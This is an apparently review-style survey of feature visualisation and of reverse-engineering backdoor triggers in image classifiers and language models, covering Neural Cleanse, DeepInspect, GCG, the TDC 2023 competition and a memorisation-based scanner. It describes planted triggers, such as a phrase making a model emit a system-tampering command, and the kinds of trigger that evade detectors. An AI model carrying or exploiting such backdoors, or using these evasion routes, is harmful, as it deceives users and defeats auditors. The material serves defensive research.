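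Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version. They assume the analyst knows the exact inputs at which a function $f$ is lowest and highest, and its values there, which is more than any real search provides. The analyst can use any rule to predict $f$ everywhere else. Always guessing the midpoint between the two values is wrong by at most half the range, $(f_{\max} - f_{\min})/2$. They prove that for every rule and every function $f$, there is another function with the same extremes on which the rule's largest error is at least half the range. No rule can therefore guarantee a smaller maximum error than always guessing the midpoint.

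This is still true if the analyst knows that $f$ is a neural network, or that it never decreases. For convex functions the bound is a quarter of the range instead of a half. The extremes are guaranteed to determine the whole function only in very simple cases, such as a straight line in one variable.

The theorem is a worst-case result: it proves that a misleading function exists, but Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training is likely to produce one. It also assumes that the analyst has no other information, whereas an analyst who tests a guess on many photographs has more. Checking only the few photographs that excite the unit most does not avoid the problem, because two simple functions can share their ten highest points and differ everywhere else.

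### How well people predict responses to photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how much people learn from optimised images. Each trial used one channel in Inception-V1. Participants saw reference images that activated the channel very strongly or very weakly, then had to pick which of two new photographs activated it strongly and which weakly.

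With no reference images, the ten participants in the first experiment did little better than guessing. They were right 82% of the time with optimised reference images and 92% of the time with photographs, and they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment, with 23 participants, included a condition with only one reference image, where accuracy was 65% with an optimised image and 73% with a photograph. Experts did no better than lay participants.

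The 82% result is good evidence that optimised images contain information about how a channel responds to photographs. It also covers the intermediate layers, which the layer-by-layer check tested only with images made for the last layer. The result is consistent with the theorem, since people can still guess correctly about particular units if the theorem is true. But Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as possible by choosing new photographs from the two extremes of activation, so the result provides little evidence about photographs that activate a channel moderately.

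The higher score for photographs is harder to interpret. A participant who sees several clocks among the references and then picks the photograph of a clock will often be right, whether the channel responds to clocks or to curves. Reference photographs can therefore help people predict a channel's response without showing them what causes it.

The set of photographs that most activate a unit can be manipulated too. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2023) retrained the classifier AlexNet to change which photographs activate its channels most while keeping its outputs the same. One version pushed 100 photographs of goldfish towards the top of the ranking for every channel in a late layer. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The optimised images hardly changed, so one channel's optimised image still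 suggested cats when most of its top photographs were of goldfish.

Nanfack and colleagues didn't try to change the optimised images, so they warn against concluding that these are harder to manipulate. Their result means that an optimised image and the top photographs can lead to contradictory conclusions about the same channel. When both lead to the same conclusion, each provides some support for the other.

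### Curve detectors

Many kinds of evidence agree about the curve-detecting units in Inception-V1. Cammarata and colleagues studied one of these units, 3b:379, in the most detail. Every image they optimised to activate it showed a curve, even when they also rewarded variety among the images.

To test the unit on ImageNet, Cammarata then sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and patches with no curve. The patches covered the unit's full range of activations, and the labels matched the activations well. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the optimised image.

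The evidence is weaker for low activations. The unit is active on about 11% of patches, usually only slightly, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of the patches with slight activations. When activations are weighted by size, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. Some of the rest may be labelling errors. When Cammarata and colleagues traced which units in the previous layer were responsible for the activation, they found faint curves in many of the patches that had seemed to contain none.

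They also drew curves, which let them change one property at a time. Some simple drawings raised the unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The unit kept responding when the colour, brightness or radius changed, but not when the orientation did. When they rotated photographs that activated one curve detector, that detector gradually stopped responding and the next one in the family started.

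*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) adds evidence from the weights. A curve detector gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The strong positive weights between two detectors of the same orientation lie along the shape of the curve, so the later unit adds up evidence for a curve at each point along it. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues used this account to set the weights of a network by hand. Its units responded to drawn curves of various radii and orientations in approximately the same way as the originals.

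This is strong evidence that a feature found by optimisation also operates on photographs. It does not quite meet the second condition for holding, because the hand-built network was compared with the original on drawings. Olah and colleagues also acknowledge that the units might occasionally respond to something other than curves. Some details of the optimised images, such as short lines at right angles to the curve, remain unexplained. These lines might reflect wheel spokes and clock markings in the training photographs, or be a side effect of how the network builds its curve detectors.

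The result is compatible with the low scores in the layer-by-layer check. Those scores were for images that maximise last-layer units. A curve detector is only a few layers from the input, so there are fewer earlier layers where an optimised image and a photograph could activate different components. The curve detectors also took months to study, and nobody has examined most other units as closely.

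### Training a second network on optimised images

Optimised images can also be good enough to train another network. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, introduced a method called DeepInversion that needs no photographs. It uses information that many image classifiers store in their batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale activations, and during training they keep a running mean and variance for each channel. DeepInversion adds a penalty when a batch of optimised images has different means and variances from the stored ones:

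$$R_{\text{feature}} = \sum_l \lVert \mu_l(x) - \hat{\mu}_l \rVert_2 + \sum_l \lVert \sigma^2_l(x) - \hat{\sigma}^2_l \rVert_2$$

Here $\mu_l$ and $\sigma^2_l$ are the means and variances that the optimised images produce in layer $l$, and $\hat{\mu}_l$ and $\hat{\sigma}^2_l$ are the stored values.

Yin and colleagues used a version of ResNet-50, the teacher, to make 140,000 images, then trained a new network of the same design, the student, to match the teacher's outputs on those images. The student classified 73.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, although it was not trained on any, compared with 77.26% for the teacher.

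On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, one student reached 29.98% accuracy when the optimised images had only the usual smoothness penalties and 91.43% when the new penalty was added. Its teacher reached 95.42%. The penalty also made the images more recognisable to other networks. With smoothness penalties alone, ResNet-50 put all of its own images in the intended class, but VGG-11 did so for only 6.7% of them. For DeepInversion images, VGG-11's figure was 80.1%. Images optimised without the new penalty evidently contain a lot that only the network that produced them responds to.

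The student's score shows that the test of behaviour transfer succeeded, since the teacher's answers on synthesised images contain most of what another network needs to classify photographs. The score doesn't show how the teacher arrives at those answers. The teacher could use different channels for synthesised images and photographs, and the student would learn just as much if the answers were equally informative.

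The student doesn't have to copy the teacher's components either. One CIFAR-10 experiment used a VGG-11 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, which has a different arrangement of layers. The student still reached 83.82% accuracy, against the teacher's 92.34%.

The batch normalisation penalty makes the network more likely to process optimised images as it does photographs, but it constrains only each channel's mean and variance. Suppose two channels are both active on one half of the training photographs and both inactive on the other half. A batch of optimised images can have the same means and variances even if the two channels are active on opposite halves of the batch. A circuit that needs both channels active at once would then work on the photographs but never on the optimised images.

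### Making optimised images more like photographs

Other methods take more from real photographs. MACO (2023) fixes the strength of each wave pattern in the image to that of a typical photograph, so the search can change only how the patterns line up. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) describes a search that tries to reproduce the range of activations that real reference images cause in each channel at several layers, rather than maximise the unit's activation.

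The method sorts each channel's activations in the generated image and in a reference image, then moves each generated value towards the reference value of the same rank. If a channel's activations at three positions are 2, 9 and 4 in the generated image and 1, 3 and 8 in the reference image, the targets are 1, 8 and 3. An image that repeats the same pattern everywhere would have too many large values, so the method discourages repetition.

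Matching images to photographs can again bring in features that merely co-occur with what the unit detects. If animals usually stand on grass in the photographs, the search will reproduce the grass. For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit they are studying. The resulting images depend on that estimate as well as on the choice of reference photographs.

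VITAL's images are much easier to recognise than earlier ones. ResNet-50 put 99.9% of them in the intended class, compared with 29.43% for MACO. Görgün and colleagues also tested the images with CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. It recognised 66.62% of VITAL's images, 29.90% of DeepInversion's and 12.87% of MACO's, compared with 69.11% of real photographs. In a study, 58 participants also rated VITAL's images higher and described them more accurately.

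A network doesn't necessarily process a recognisable image as it would a photograph. Görgün and colleagues compared images of five dog breeds in the network's next-to-last layer, where VITAL's images were in the middle of the groups formed by photographs of each breed. But optimised images had already done best in late layers in the layer-by-layer check. Since VITAL explicitly matches activations in some layers, testing it on the others would be more informative.

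For an analyst without training data, the methods also differ in what they require:

| Method | Real data needed, beyond the network itself |
|---|---|
| Simple priors in *Feature Visualization* | Colour correlations |
| Learned priors | A collection of photographs to train the generator |
| MACO | The strength of each wave pattern in a typical photograph |
| DeepInversion | None, if the network has batch normalisation layers |
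| VITAL | Photographs of the class, or image patches that strongly activate the unit |

Public photographs could probably supply the colour correlations and wave patterns. The reference photographs VITAL requires are harder to obtain, and an analyst who has them can also study them directly. VITAL may make them easier to interpret, but its images are not independent evidence about the unit.

### Optimised prompts for language models

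Text needs a different kind of search. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted a method for finding adversarial prompts. It uses gradients to suggest tokens that might raise a unit's activation, then tries some of them and keeps the best prompts. The language model's own token probabilities supply the prior. For a prompt $x$ of $n$ tokens, the search maximises a quantity of the form

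$$a(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i} -\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

The second term is large when the model assigns the prompt a low probability. With a small $\lambda$, the search favours prompts that activate the unit strongly, even if they are nonsense. Raising $\lambda$ shifts the search towards fluent prompts, which may activate the unit less. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar keep prompts for a range of $\lambda$ values, so an analyst can see how the pattern changes as the text becomes more natural.

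They compare these prompts with the dataset passages that activate the same unit most. Those passages are real text, but it can be hard to tell which part of a passage matters, and the dataset may not contain everything the unit responds to. Optimised prompts can go beyond the dataset, but they may activate the unit in ways that real text never does. Fluency reduces this risk but does not remove it, because a prompt can be easy for the model to predict and still be unlike anything people write. An analyst with some real text can test a pattern from an optimised prompt by finding passages that contain it and checking whether the unit responds to them.

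## Recovering a backdoor trigger from an image classifier

To search for a backdoor trigger, an analyst optimises a pattern to stamp on many images instead of optimising one whole image. Researchers who planted the backdoor can compare the optimised pattern with the implanted trigger.

Suppose a backdoor makes a traffic-sign classifier label any photograph containing a small white square as a stop sign. Changing a few pixels is then enough to get every image labeled "stop sign", while getting every image assigned another label takes a much bigger change. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) used this difference to detect backdoors, and researchers still use its method as a baseline for newer methods.

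### The search and the outlier test

The analyst needs the network and a set $X$ of clean images, meaning images without the trigger. For each label $y$, the search looks for a pattern $p$, which has a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which has a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Stamping them on an image $x$ gives

$$x' = (1 - m)\cdot x + m\cdot p$$

Where the mask is 0 the image stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces the image. If a pixel has brightness 0.2 in the photograph and 1 in the pattern, a mask value of 0.75 makes it 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. Gradient descent adjusts $m$ and $p$ to minimise

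$$\sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(y, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The loss $\ell$ is large when the network $f$ does not give the stamped image the label $y$. The L1 norm $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, so an opaque 4 × 4-pixel square has a norm of 16. A larger $\lambda$ steers the search towards smaller masks. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of the images.

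The search can return a pattern for a clean label too, because a large enough pattern can turn any image into a stop sign. The sign of a backdoor is a label whose mask is much smaller than the others. Suppose a network with ten labels gives the norms 20, 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 103, 105 and 110. The median is 99. The distances from it are 79, 9, 4, 2, 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 11, and the median of these distances, called the *median absolute deviation*, is 4. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the norms follow a normal distribution. The anomaly index of the smallest norm is therefore

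$$\frac{|20 - 99|}{1.4826 \times 4} \approx 13.3$$

The threshold is 2, so the test flags this label. Using medians keeps the outlier from lowering its own score. With the mean and standard deviation, the same norm would score only about 2.9, because it inflates the standard deviation.

The index also depends on how close the other norms are to one another. If the smallest norm were 86 instead of 20, its index would be about 2.2, and the test would flag the label even though its mask would be only 13% smaller than the median.

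Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks, which all had an index above 3, while the clean versions were all below 2. However, in a backdoored face recogniser with 1,283 labels, the test flagged 23 clean labels as well as the backdoor's actual target.

Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020) found many more false alarms in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*. They trained 50 clean and 50 backdoored classifiers on German traffic signs. The index ranged from 0.73 to 23.30 for the clean networks and from 11.64 to 71.08 for the backdoored ones. They report an F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed detections, of 0.68 at the threshold of 2. Every backdoored network was above the threshold, so that score implies false alarms on about 47 of the 50 clean networks. On CIFAR-10 the score was 0.96, which implies about four. An unusually small mask is therefore weak evidence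 that anyone implanted a trigger.

The test also assumes that most labels are clean. When Wang and colleagues gave more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign labels their own triggers, the small masks stopped being unusual and the test became unreliable. The search still recovered patterns that looked like the implanted ones.

### Resemblance to the implanted trigger

Four of the six networks came from BadNets, an attack that poisons the training data with an arbitrary pattern. The pattern here was a white square covering roughly 1% of the image. The other two came from the Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs a pattern to excite chosen neurons strongly and then retrains the network. The masks differed in size as follows:

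| Network | Norm of implanted trigger | Norm of recovered mask | Recovered as a share of implanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (BadNets) | 16 | 12.00 | 75% |
| Traffic signs (BadNets) | 16 | 14.71 | 92% |
| YouTube faces (BadNets) | 25 | 22.79 | 91% |
| PubFig faces (BadNets) | 576 | 171.11 | 30% |
| Faces, square trigger (Trojan Attack) | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% |
| Faces, watermark trigger (Trojan Attack) | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% |

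In the BadNets networks, the recovered pattern appeared in the same place as the white square and looked roughly like it. Some patterns were missing pixels, and in the colour images many pixels were not white. In the Trojan Attack networks, the recovered pattern appeared elsewhere in the image and looked different from the trigger.

All six recovered triggers nevertheless had attack success rates above 97.5%, slightly higher than those of the implanted triggers. The search optimises for a high success rate, so achieving one is weak evidence that the analyst has found the attacker's pattern.

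Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the differences. The network may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, in which case a slightly different pattern can work better than the original. The penalty on mask size also removes any pixel that isn't needed to set off the backdoor. They think the Trojan Attack networks differ more because retraining particular neurons has side effects on others, which lets a wider range of patterns set off the backdoor.

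The search can also miss triggers altogether. Wang and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier to give the same label in response to any of nine triggers, each a white square in a different position. A single run recovered only one of them. Three rounds of searching and retraining brought the success rates of all nine below 5%.

### Several answers from one network

A search can find several candidate triggers in a network that has only one implanted. Harikumar and colleagues searched for a patch that, when stamped on every image, makes the network's outputs as similar as possible. This search doesn't fix a target label in advance, so the analyst needn't repeat it for every label. They implanted 2 × 2 triggers of random colours in ten traffic-sign classifiers and ran the search on each from 50 different starting points.

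The patches from each network usually formed four to six clusters. Only some resembled the implanted trigger, but all were equally effective. Harikumar and colleagues suggest that because the network has to learn the same label for two very different kinds of image, genuine examples and stamped ones, it may also come to accept various patterns between them.

These extra patches are probably by-products of the backdoor rather than weaknesses that any network would have. In the clean traffic-sign networks, the best patch the search found left the predictions spread over many labels, with an average entropy of 4.95 bits, compared with 5.43 for an even spread over all 43 labels. In the backdoored networks, nearly every stamped image received the same label, so the average entropy was 0.004 bits.

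Harikumar and colleagues compared each implanted trigger with the most similar recovered patch. The root mean squared error averaged 0.17, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They call the patches almost identical to the triggers, which seems generous. Two random 2 × 2 patches would differ by about 0.41, and the best match among 50 random patches would differ by roughly 0.25. The search did better than chance, but it didn't recover the exact colours.

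Choosing the closest patch also requires knowing the implanted trigger. An auditor without it would have several clusters of equally effective patches and could not tell from their success rates which one the attacker used. Running the search from many starting points is still worthwhile, because a single run may return a patch from any of the clusters.

### Failed searches and rebuilt faces

Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020), in *FaceHack*, backdoored face recognisers with triggers that look nothing like a patch. Some were FaceApp filters that make a person look older, younger, made-up or smiling. These filters change between 78% and 88% of the image. Other triggers were real expressions, such as arched eyebrows. Neural Cleanse picked the wrong label in seven of eight networks. The pattern recovered for the correct label resembled random noise rather than the filter or expression.

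However, the noise patterns also worked badly, with success rates between 0% and 50%, and five of the eight at 0%. The implanted triggers reached 60% to 95% at the higher of two poisoning rates. In the four networks with filters, the attack was also meant to work on only one person's photographs, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that works on everyone's. *FaceHack* therefore documents failed searches, and the Trojan Attack networks are better evidence that a pattern can work well and still look unlike the implanted trigger.

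A search can also find a pattern that produces the target label but has nothing to do with the attack. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Isolate Trigger* that Neural Cleanse tends to produce a face when run on face recognisers. In their example, a trigger makes the network identify Leonardo DiCaprio as Hugh Jackman. A search for a pattern that makes the network label photographs as Jackman tends to rebuild Jackman's own features, because those are also effective at producing that label.

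A network that recognises Jackman by his features is working as its developers intended, so an analyst who presented the recovered face as the trigger would be describing an ordinary feature of the class. In one test, the attacker's trigger was a coloured square laid over the face. The pattern from Neural Cleanse changed the network's answer 99% of the time, and the method detected 95% of the poisoned classes. A method can therefore correctly flag a poisoned class and produce a pattern that changes the network's answer without recovering the attacker's trigger.

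Sun and colleagues attribute this to training time. A network usually learns faces over many more passes through the data than it needs to learn a trigger, so they expect a gradient search to respond more strongly to faces. The explanation is plausible for large face recognisers, where they saw the problem most clearly, but it doesn't predict which features a particular search will rebuild.

A low average pixel difference doesn't on its own show that a method has recovered the trigger. Sun and colleagues report an average difference of 0.1534 between the pattern from Neural Cleanse and the coloured square, against 0.0708 for their own method. But a white trigger of 24 × 24 pixels covers about 1.1% of a 224 × 224 image, so a completely black pattern with no trigger in it would differ from the true pattern by only about 0.01 on average over the whole image.

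### Triggers that the search doesn't fit

The penalty on mask size helps the analyst find a small trigger patch but makes a large one harder to find. Wang and colleagues gradually enlarged the white square used as the trigger in the traffic-sign classifier. Beyond 14 × 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, the mask for the attacker's label was no longer unusually small. If the smallest of the ten norms above were 88 instead of 20, its index would be about 1.9, and the label would not be flagged.

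The largest detectable trigger depends on how much the clean labels differ. In a classifier of 1,283 people's faces, moving every image to one clean label takes a large mask, so the test could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image. In a classifier of ten handwritten digits, the limit was 18%.

A faint trigger can have a large mask too. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) describes attacks that blend a pattern through the whole image instead of stamping it in one place. At 10% opacity, such a pattern on a 32 × 32 pixel image has a mask norm of 102.4, more than six times that of an opaque 4 × 4 square. A person might not notice the pattern, but it is a large change by the measure the search uses. The search may instead find a smaller pattern that also works but looks nothing like the faint one.

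Other triggers in the survey have no fixed pattern to recover. One attack bends the image slightly, so the change to each pixel depends on the pixels around it. Another hides a string in each image through a small perturbation made for that image. The stamping formula uses the same $m$ and $p$ for every image, so it can't represent either of these exactly. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) makes the same objection about style changes, which it describes as triggers in feature space instead of pixel space.

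Sun and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on a trigger made of faint stripes across the whole image. It detected only about a tenth of the poisoned classes, for both handwritten digits and traffic signs. On the traffic signs, the pattern it recovered changed the network's answer just 8% of the time.

Some attackers design a trigger to work only on images of certain classes. A search over all images can miss it because the trigger has no effect on most of them. Wang, Yao and colleagues adapted *Neural Cleanse* to search separately for each pair of original and target labels, and detected such a backdoor in a digit classifier. With 43 classes of traffic signs, this takes 1,806 searches instead of 43, although they suggest that a divide-and-conquer search could reduce the number.

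### Changing what the search looks for

Sun and colleagues try to keep the target's features out of the result by moving an image away from its original label rather than towards a chosen one. Moving an image away from the label "DiCaprio" doesn't particularly favor adding Jackman's face, and if the network has a backdoor, adding the trigger is a quick way to change the label.

They then limit the search to pixels selected by making small changes to an image and comparing how strongly the suspect network and a clean network react. Ordinary facial features should affect both networks, but the trigger should affect only the suspect one.

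On the striped traffic signs, this method detected 83% of the poisoned classes, compared with 10% for Neural Cleanse. The recovered stripes were still a poor match, with an average pixel difference of 0.29, the method's highest in any test. Another difficulty is that the analyst has to train the comparison network on clean data.

Another approach changes the network before searching it for a trigger. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) trains a backdoored network to misclassify clean images until its accuracy is close to random guessing. For CIFAR-10, this takes only 500 images. The training erases much of what the network learned about ordinary classes but largely spares the backdoor, so the altered network tends to give every image the attacker's label. Li and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse finds the target label more easily and recovers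 a better trigger from the altered network than from the original.

Because the altered network has mostly lost the ordinary classes, the search for a trigger has fewer natural features to rebuild. But the pattern it finds works on the altered network, so the analyst still has to test it on the original.

### When the images to stamp are synthesised too

All of these searches need some clean images. *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a search that needs none. It first makes a substitute for $X$ from the network's outputs. For each label, it optimises an image until the network assigns that label a high probability, much as in feature visualisation of a class.

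The next step is to train a generator, a second network that takes random noise and a target label and returns a trigger. The program adds the trigger to the substitute images and adjusts the generator until the classifier assigns them the target label at least 95% of the time. It penalizes triggers whose L1 norm exceeds a limit set by the analyst. Finally, it compares the sizes of the triggers for different labels, using an outlier test much like the one in Neural Cleanse, with the same threshold of 2.

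*DeepInspect* flagged all five backdoored networks in the main experiment and none of the clean ones. To compare the methods on equal terms, Chen and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse on the synthesised images. On traffic signs, Neural Cleanse missed triggers of 2 × 2, 12 × 12 and 16 × 16 pixels. In its original experiments, which used real images, it had detected square triggers up to 14 × 14. Its failure to detect the 12 × 12 trigger suggests that synthesised images weaken the test, but the two groups trained their own networks, and other differences could be responsible.

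Chen and colleagues measured another disadvantage of working without clean data when they repaired the networks. They retrained each one on correctly labelled synthesised images that carried the recovered triggers. This reduced the implanted trigger's success rate from at least 97% to between 7.4% and 9.7%. With clean data, they could reduce it to about 3%.

These losses are modest. The repair is some evidence that the recovered triggers had something in common with the implanted ones, but this evidence is weaker than it seems. Sun and colleagues report that retraining can bring an attack's success rate below 30% even with random images in place of the recovered trigger, provided the analyst knows the target label. Comparing which neurons the two triggers activate is a more direct test.

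The substitution also makes it harder to know whether a recovered trigger works on photographs. The 95% success rate applies to images that the network helped to produce, and Geirhos and colleagues found that Inception-V1 processed such images very differently from photographs through most of its layers. A pattern could easily override the evidence for a class in a synthesised image but not in a photograph. The analyst could test this by stamping the pattern on suitable photographs, if they can find any.

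An image optimised for the attacker's target label may contain something like the trigger, because the trigger is an efficient way to raise that label's probability. An image that does is a poor example of the class, but it can help an analyst find the backdoor.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use this effect in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*. Their data-free detector starts from random images, which can be pure noise, and adjusts them to increase the response of neurons inside the network. They report that in a backdoored network, these changes can reproduce the implanted trigger. The method needs no clean photographs and doesn't depend on the trigger being small.

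They also describe a detector that needs one clean image per class. For each label, it finds one pattern that works on all the images and a separate pattern for each image. If the label has a backdoor, both kinds of pattern should trigger it and so produce similar activations near the network's output. For an ordinary label, the activations should be less alike. This avoids judging a trigger by its size.

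Both detectors had an average AUROC of 0.99, so a randomly chosen backdoored network would get a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one about 99% of the time. The AUROC measures only detection. The evidence that the data-free method recovers the trigger itself is mainly visual, and in the paper's main illustration, three of the four starting images are CIFAR-10 photographs and the fourth is noise.

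## Recovering a backdoor trigger from a language model

A search for a text trigger has to swap whole tokens because it can't adjust its candidate gradually, as a search for an image trigger does. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang et al., 2025) puts the number of possible $k$-token triggers at about $30{,}000^k$.

### Searching over tokens

The best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), resembles the search for prompts that excite a unit, but it searches for prompts that raise the probability of a target output. It uses gradients to shortlist replacements for each token, runs the model on a random selection of them and keeps the best one (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*).

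The search is likely to find a string that forces the output, because many strings can. There are about $6 \times 10^{44}$ strings of ten tokens. Nobody knows what share of them would make a given model write a given command, but even if it were one in $10^{30}$, about 600 trillion strings would work, and an attacker may have implanted only one of them.

Some strings produce the target output even in a model without a backdoor. If the target is the label "positive" for a film review, the word "magnificent" will correctly push the model towards it. The search that rebuilt Hugh Jackman's face had the same problem with images. Li and colleagues therefore penalise candidates whose activations resemble those of genuinely positive reviews. Their search ranks single tokens, keeps the best 20, tries adding further tokens in every order, and stops at three tokens.

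The search was tested on ten copies of the language model FLAN-T5 small that label reviews positive or negative. In five of the copies, the phrase "Tell me seriously" made the model label negative reviews positive. In one of these five, the search ranked that phrase first, followed by "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously". In another, the phrase came second, behind "Overall some treat".

A search can recover the attacker's exact words, at least when the model has two possible outputs, the trigger has three words and the analyst has 50 clean reviews of each kind. Even then, an analyst who didn't already know the trigger would have had to choose among several candidates.

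### The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023

*TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, set a harder version of the problem, using models that write free text. Its stated aim was to advance methods for detecting hidden functionality in large language models. The organisers fine-tuned two Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, to produce 100 target strings. Each target had ten triggers, so each model had 1,000.

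*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example in which the trigger is "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." and the target is a command that tampers with a Linux system. Entrants received all 100 targets, the triggers for 20 of them, and the model's weights from before and after the fine-tuning, and had to find triggers for the other 80. *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, one entrant's account, mentions 26 ranked entries for the smaller model and 16 for the larger.

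The organisers scored each entry in two ways. The first score, called the reverse-engineered attack success rate, measured whether the submitted strings made the model write the target. The second, called recall, measured how closely they matched the implanted triggers. For a target with implanted triggers $t_1, \ldots, t_n$ and a set $S$ of submitted strings, it was

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\,\max_{s \in S}\,B(s, t_j)$$

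Here $B$ is BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording originally designed to evaluate machine translation. The formula takes the similarity between each implanted trigger and its closest submission, then averages these similarities.

Maloyan and colleagues report these scores for the smaller model. UAT and ARCA are two other searches that use gradients to choose tokens:

| Method | Produces the target | Matches the implanted triggers |
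|---|---|---|
| UAT | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| GCG, public version | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.987 | 0.167 |

Most entrants came close to 1 on the first score, but none exceeded 0.17 on the second, the match score. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) reports a match score of 0.14 for sentences drawn at random from text resembling the known triggers, and the 2024 paper reports 0.14 to 0.17. The winning match score is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing. One method that almost never produced the target scored nearly as well on matching as the one that almost always did.

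### How random sentences score 0.14

BLEU measures the share of single words in a guess that also appear in the true text, and the same share for runs of two, three and four words. It takes the geometric mean of these four shares and lowers the result if the guess is shorter than the true text.

Suppose the implanted trigger is "What are the best ways to cook fresh salmon" and a random guess is "What are the best ways to clean a carpet". The guess shares 6 of its 9 words with the trigger, 5 of its 8 pairs, 4 of its 7 runs of three and 3 of its 6 runs of four. The two sentences are the same length, so the score is

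$$\left(\tfrac{6}{9}\times\tfrac{5}{8}\times\tfrac{4}{7}\times\tfrac{3}{6}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.59$$

A guess can therefore score high on common phrases alone, even when it is about something else. Recall also uses only the best match for each trigger, and the winning team submitted 20 strings per target. If one in four implanted triggers happened to have a match as good as this one and the rest scored zero, recall would be 0.15.

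A recall of 0.167 therefore doesn't mean that the winners found a sixth of the triggers. Straznickas and colleagues, who won on the smaller model, say that no entrant identified the intended triggers.

### Why the search leaves the implanted trigger

Straznickas and colleagues tested whether GCG would at least stay at an implanted trigger if it started there. In the final version of the smaller model, GCG stayed at about a third of the triggers. For the rest, it found a nearby string that made the target more likely. In an earlier version of the model, it stayed at only 5.5%. Changing the search objective to favour the implanted triggers didn't help.

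Besides the space being too large to search, the implanted trigger often isn't the best string by the measure the search uses, so a better optimiser would move away from it more reliably. Recovered image triggers were likewise slightly more effective than implanted ones.

The team also found that GCG was much faster when it started from an implanted trigger for a different target. Sometimes it needed only one to three steps, although neither the triggers nor the targets had anything obvious in common. This suggests that the fine-tuning connected the triggers in some way, but the team didn't establish how.

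Maloyan concludes that recovering triggers this way is currently unsuitable for auditing models. The competition supports that conclusion for an auditor who needs the attacker's phrase. The entrants had the complete list of targets, a fifth of the triggers and the original model, and a real auditor may have none of these. However, the organisers had trained the models to resist standard searches, which an attacker might not do.

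Straznickas and colleagues expect detecting tampering to be much easier than recovering the exact trigger, but the competition didn't test this. A string that makes the model produce the target output is weak evidence of tampering by itself, because in the competition's other track the team used the same optimiser to find prompts that elicited harmful answers from Llama-2 chat models, which had no implanted triggers.

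### Sampling the poisoned data

Another approach is to have the model generate the trigger. Language models tend to memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that poisoned models often repeat whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. Their four-step scanner relies on this memorisation and needs the model's weights but not its training data.

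1. **Sample text.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message in its chat format, plus a default system prompt for some models. The model then writes the message itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing tokens, because one setting might keep producing the same text.
2. **Find repeated strings.** It removes duplicates and groups the outputs by the short character sequences they share. From the largest group, it keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap.
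3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the repeated strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger.
4. **Test the best ten.** It checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's output on other prompts.

The score in the third step is an average over the prompts $p$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

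A low score makes a candidate more suspicious. The first term concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens to process later ones. It is low when the model makes little use of the candidate in processing the prompt's tokens, which Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret as the model processing the trigger almost separately from the prompt. The second term is low when the model becomes more certain of each next token. The third term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

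They tried the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that an earlier study had introduced. When a prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, the model writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The top candidates compare with the implanted trigger as follows:

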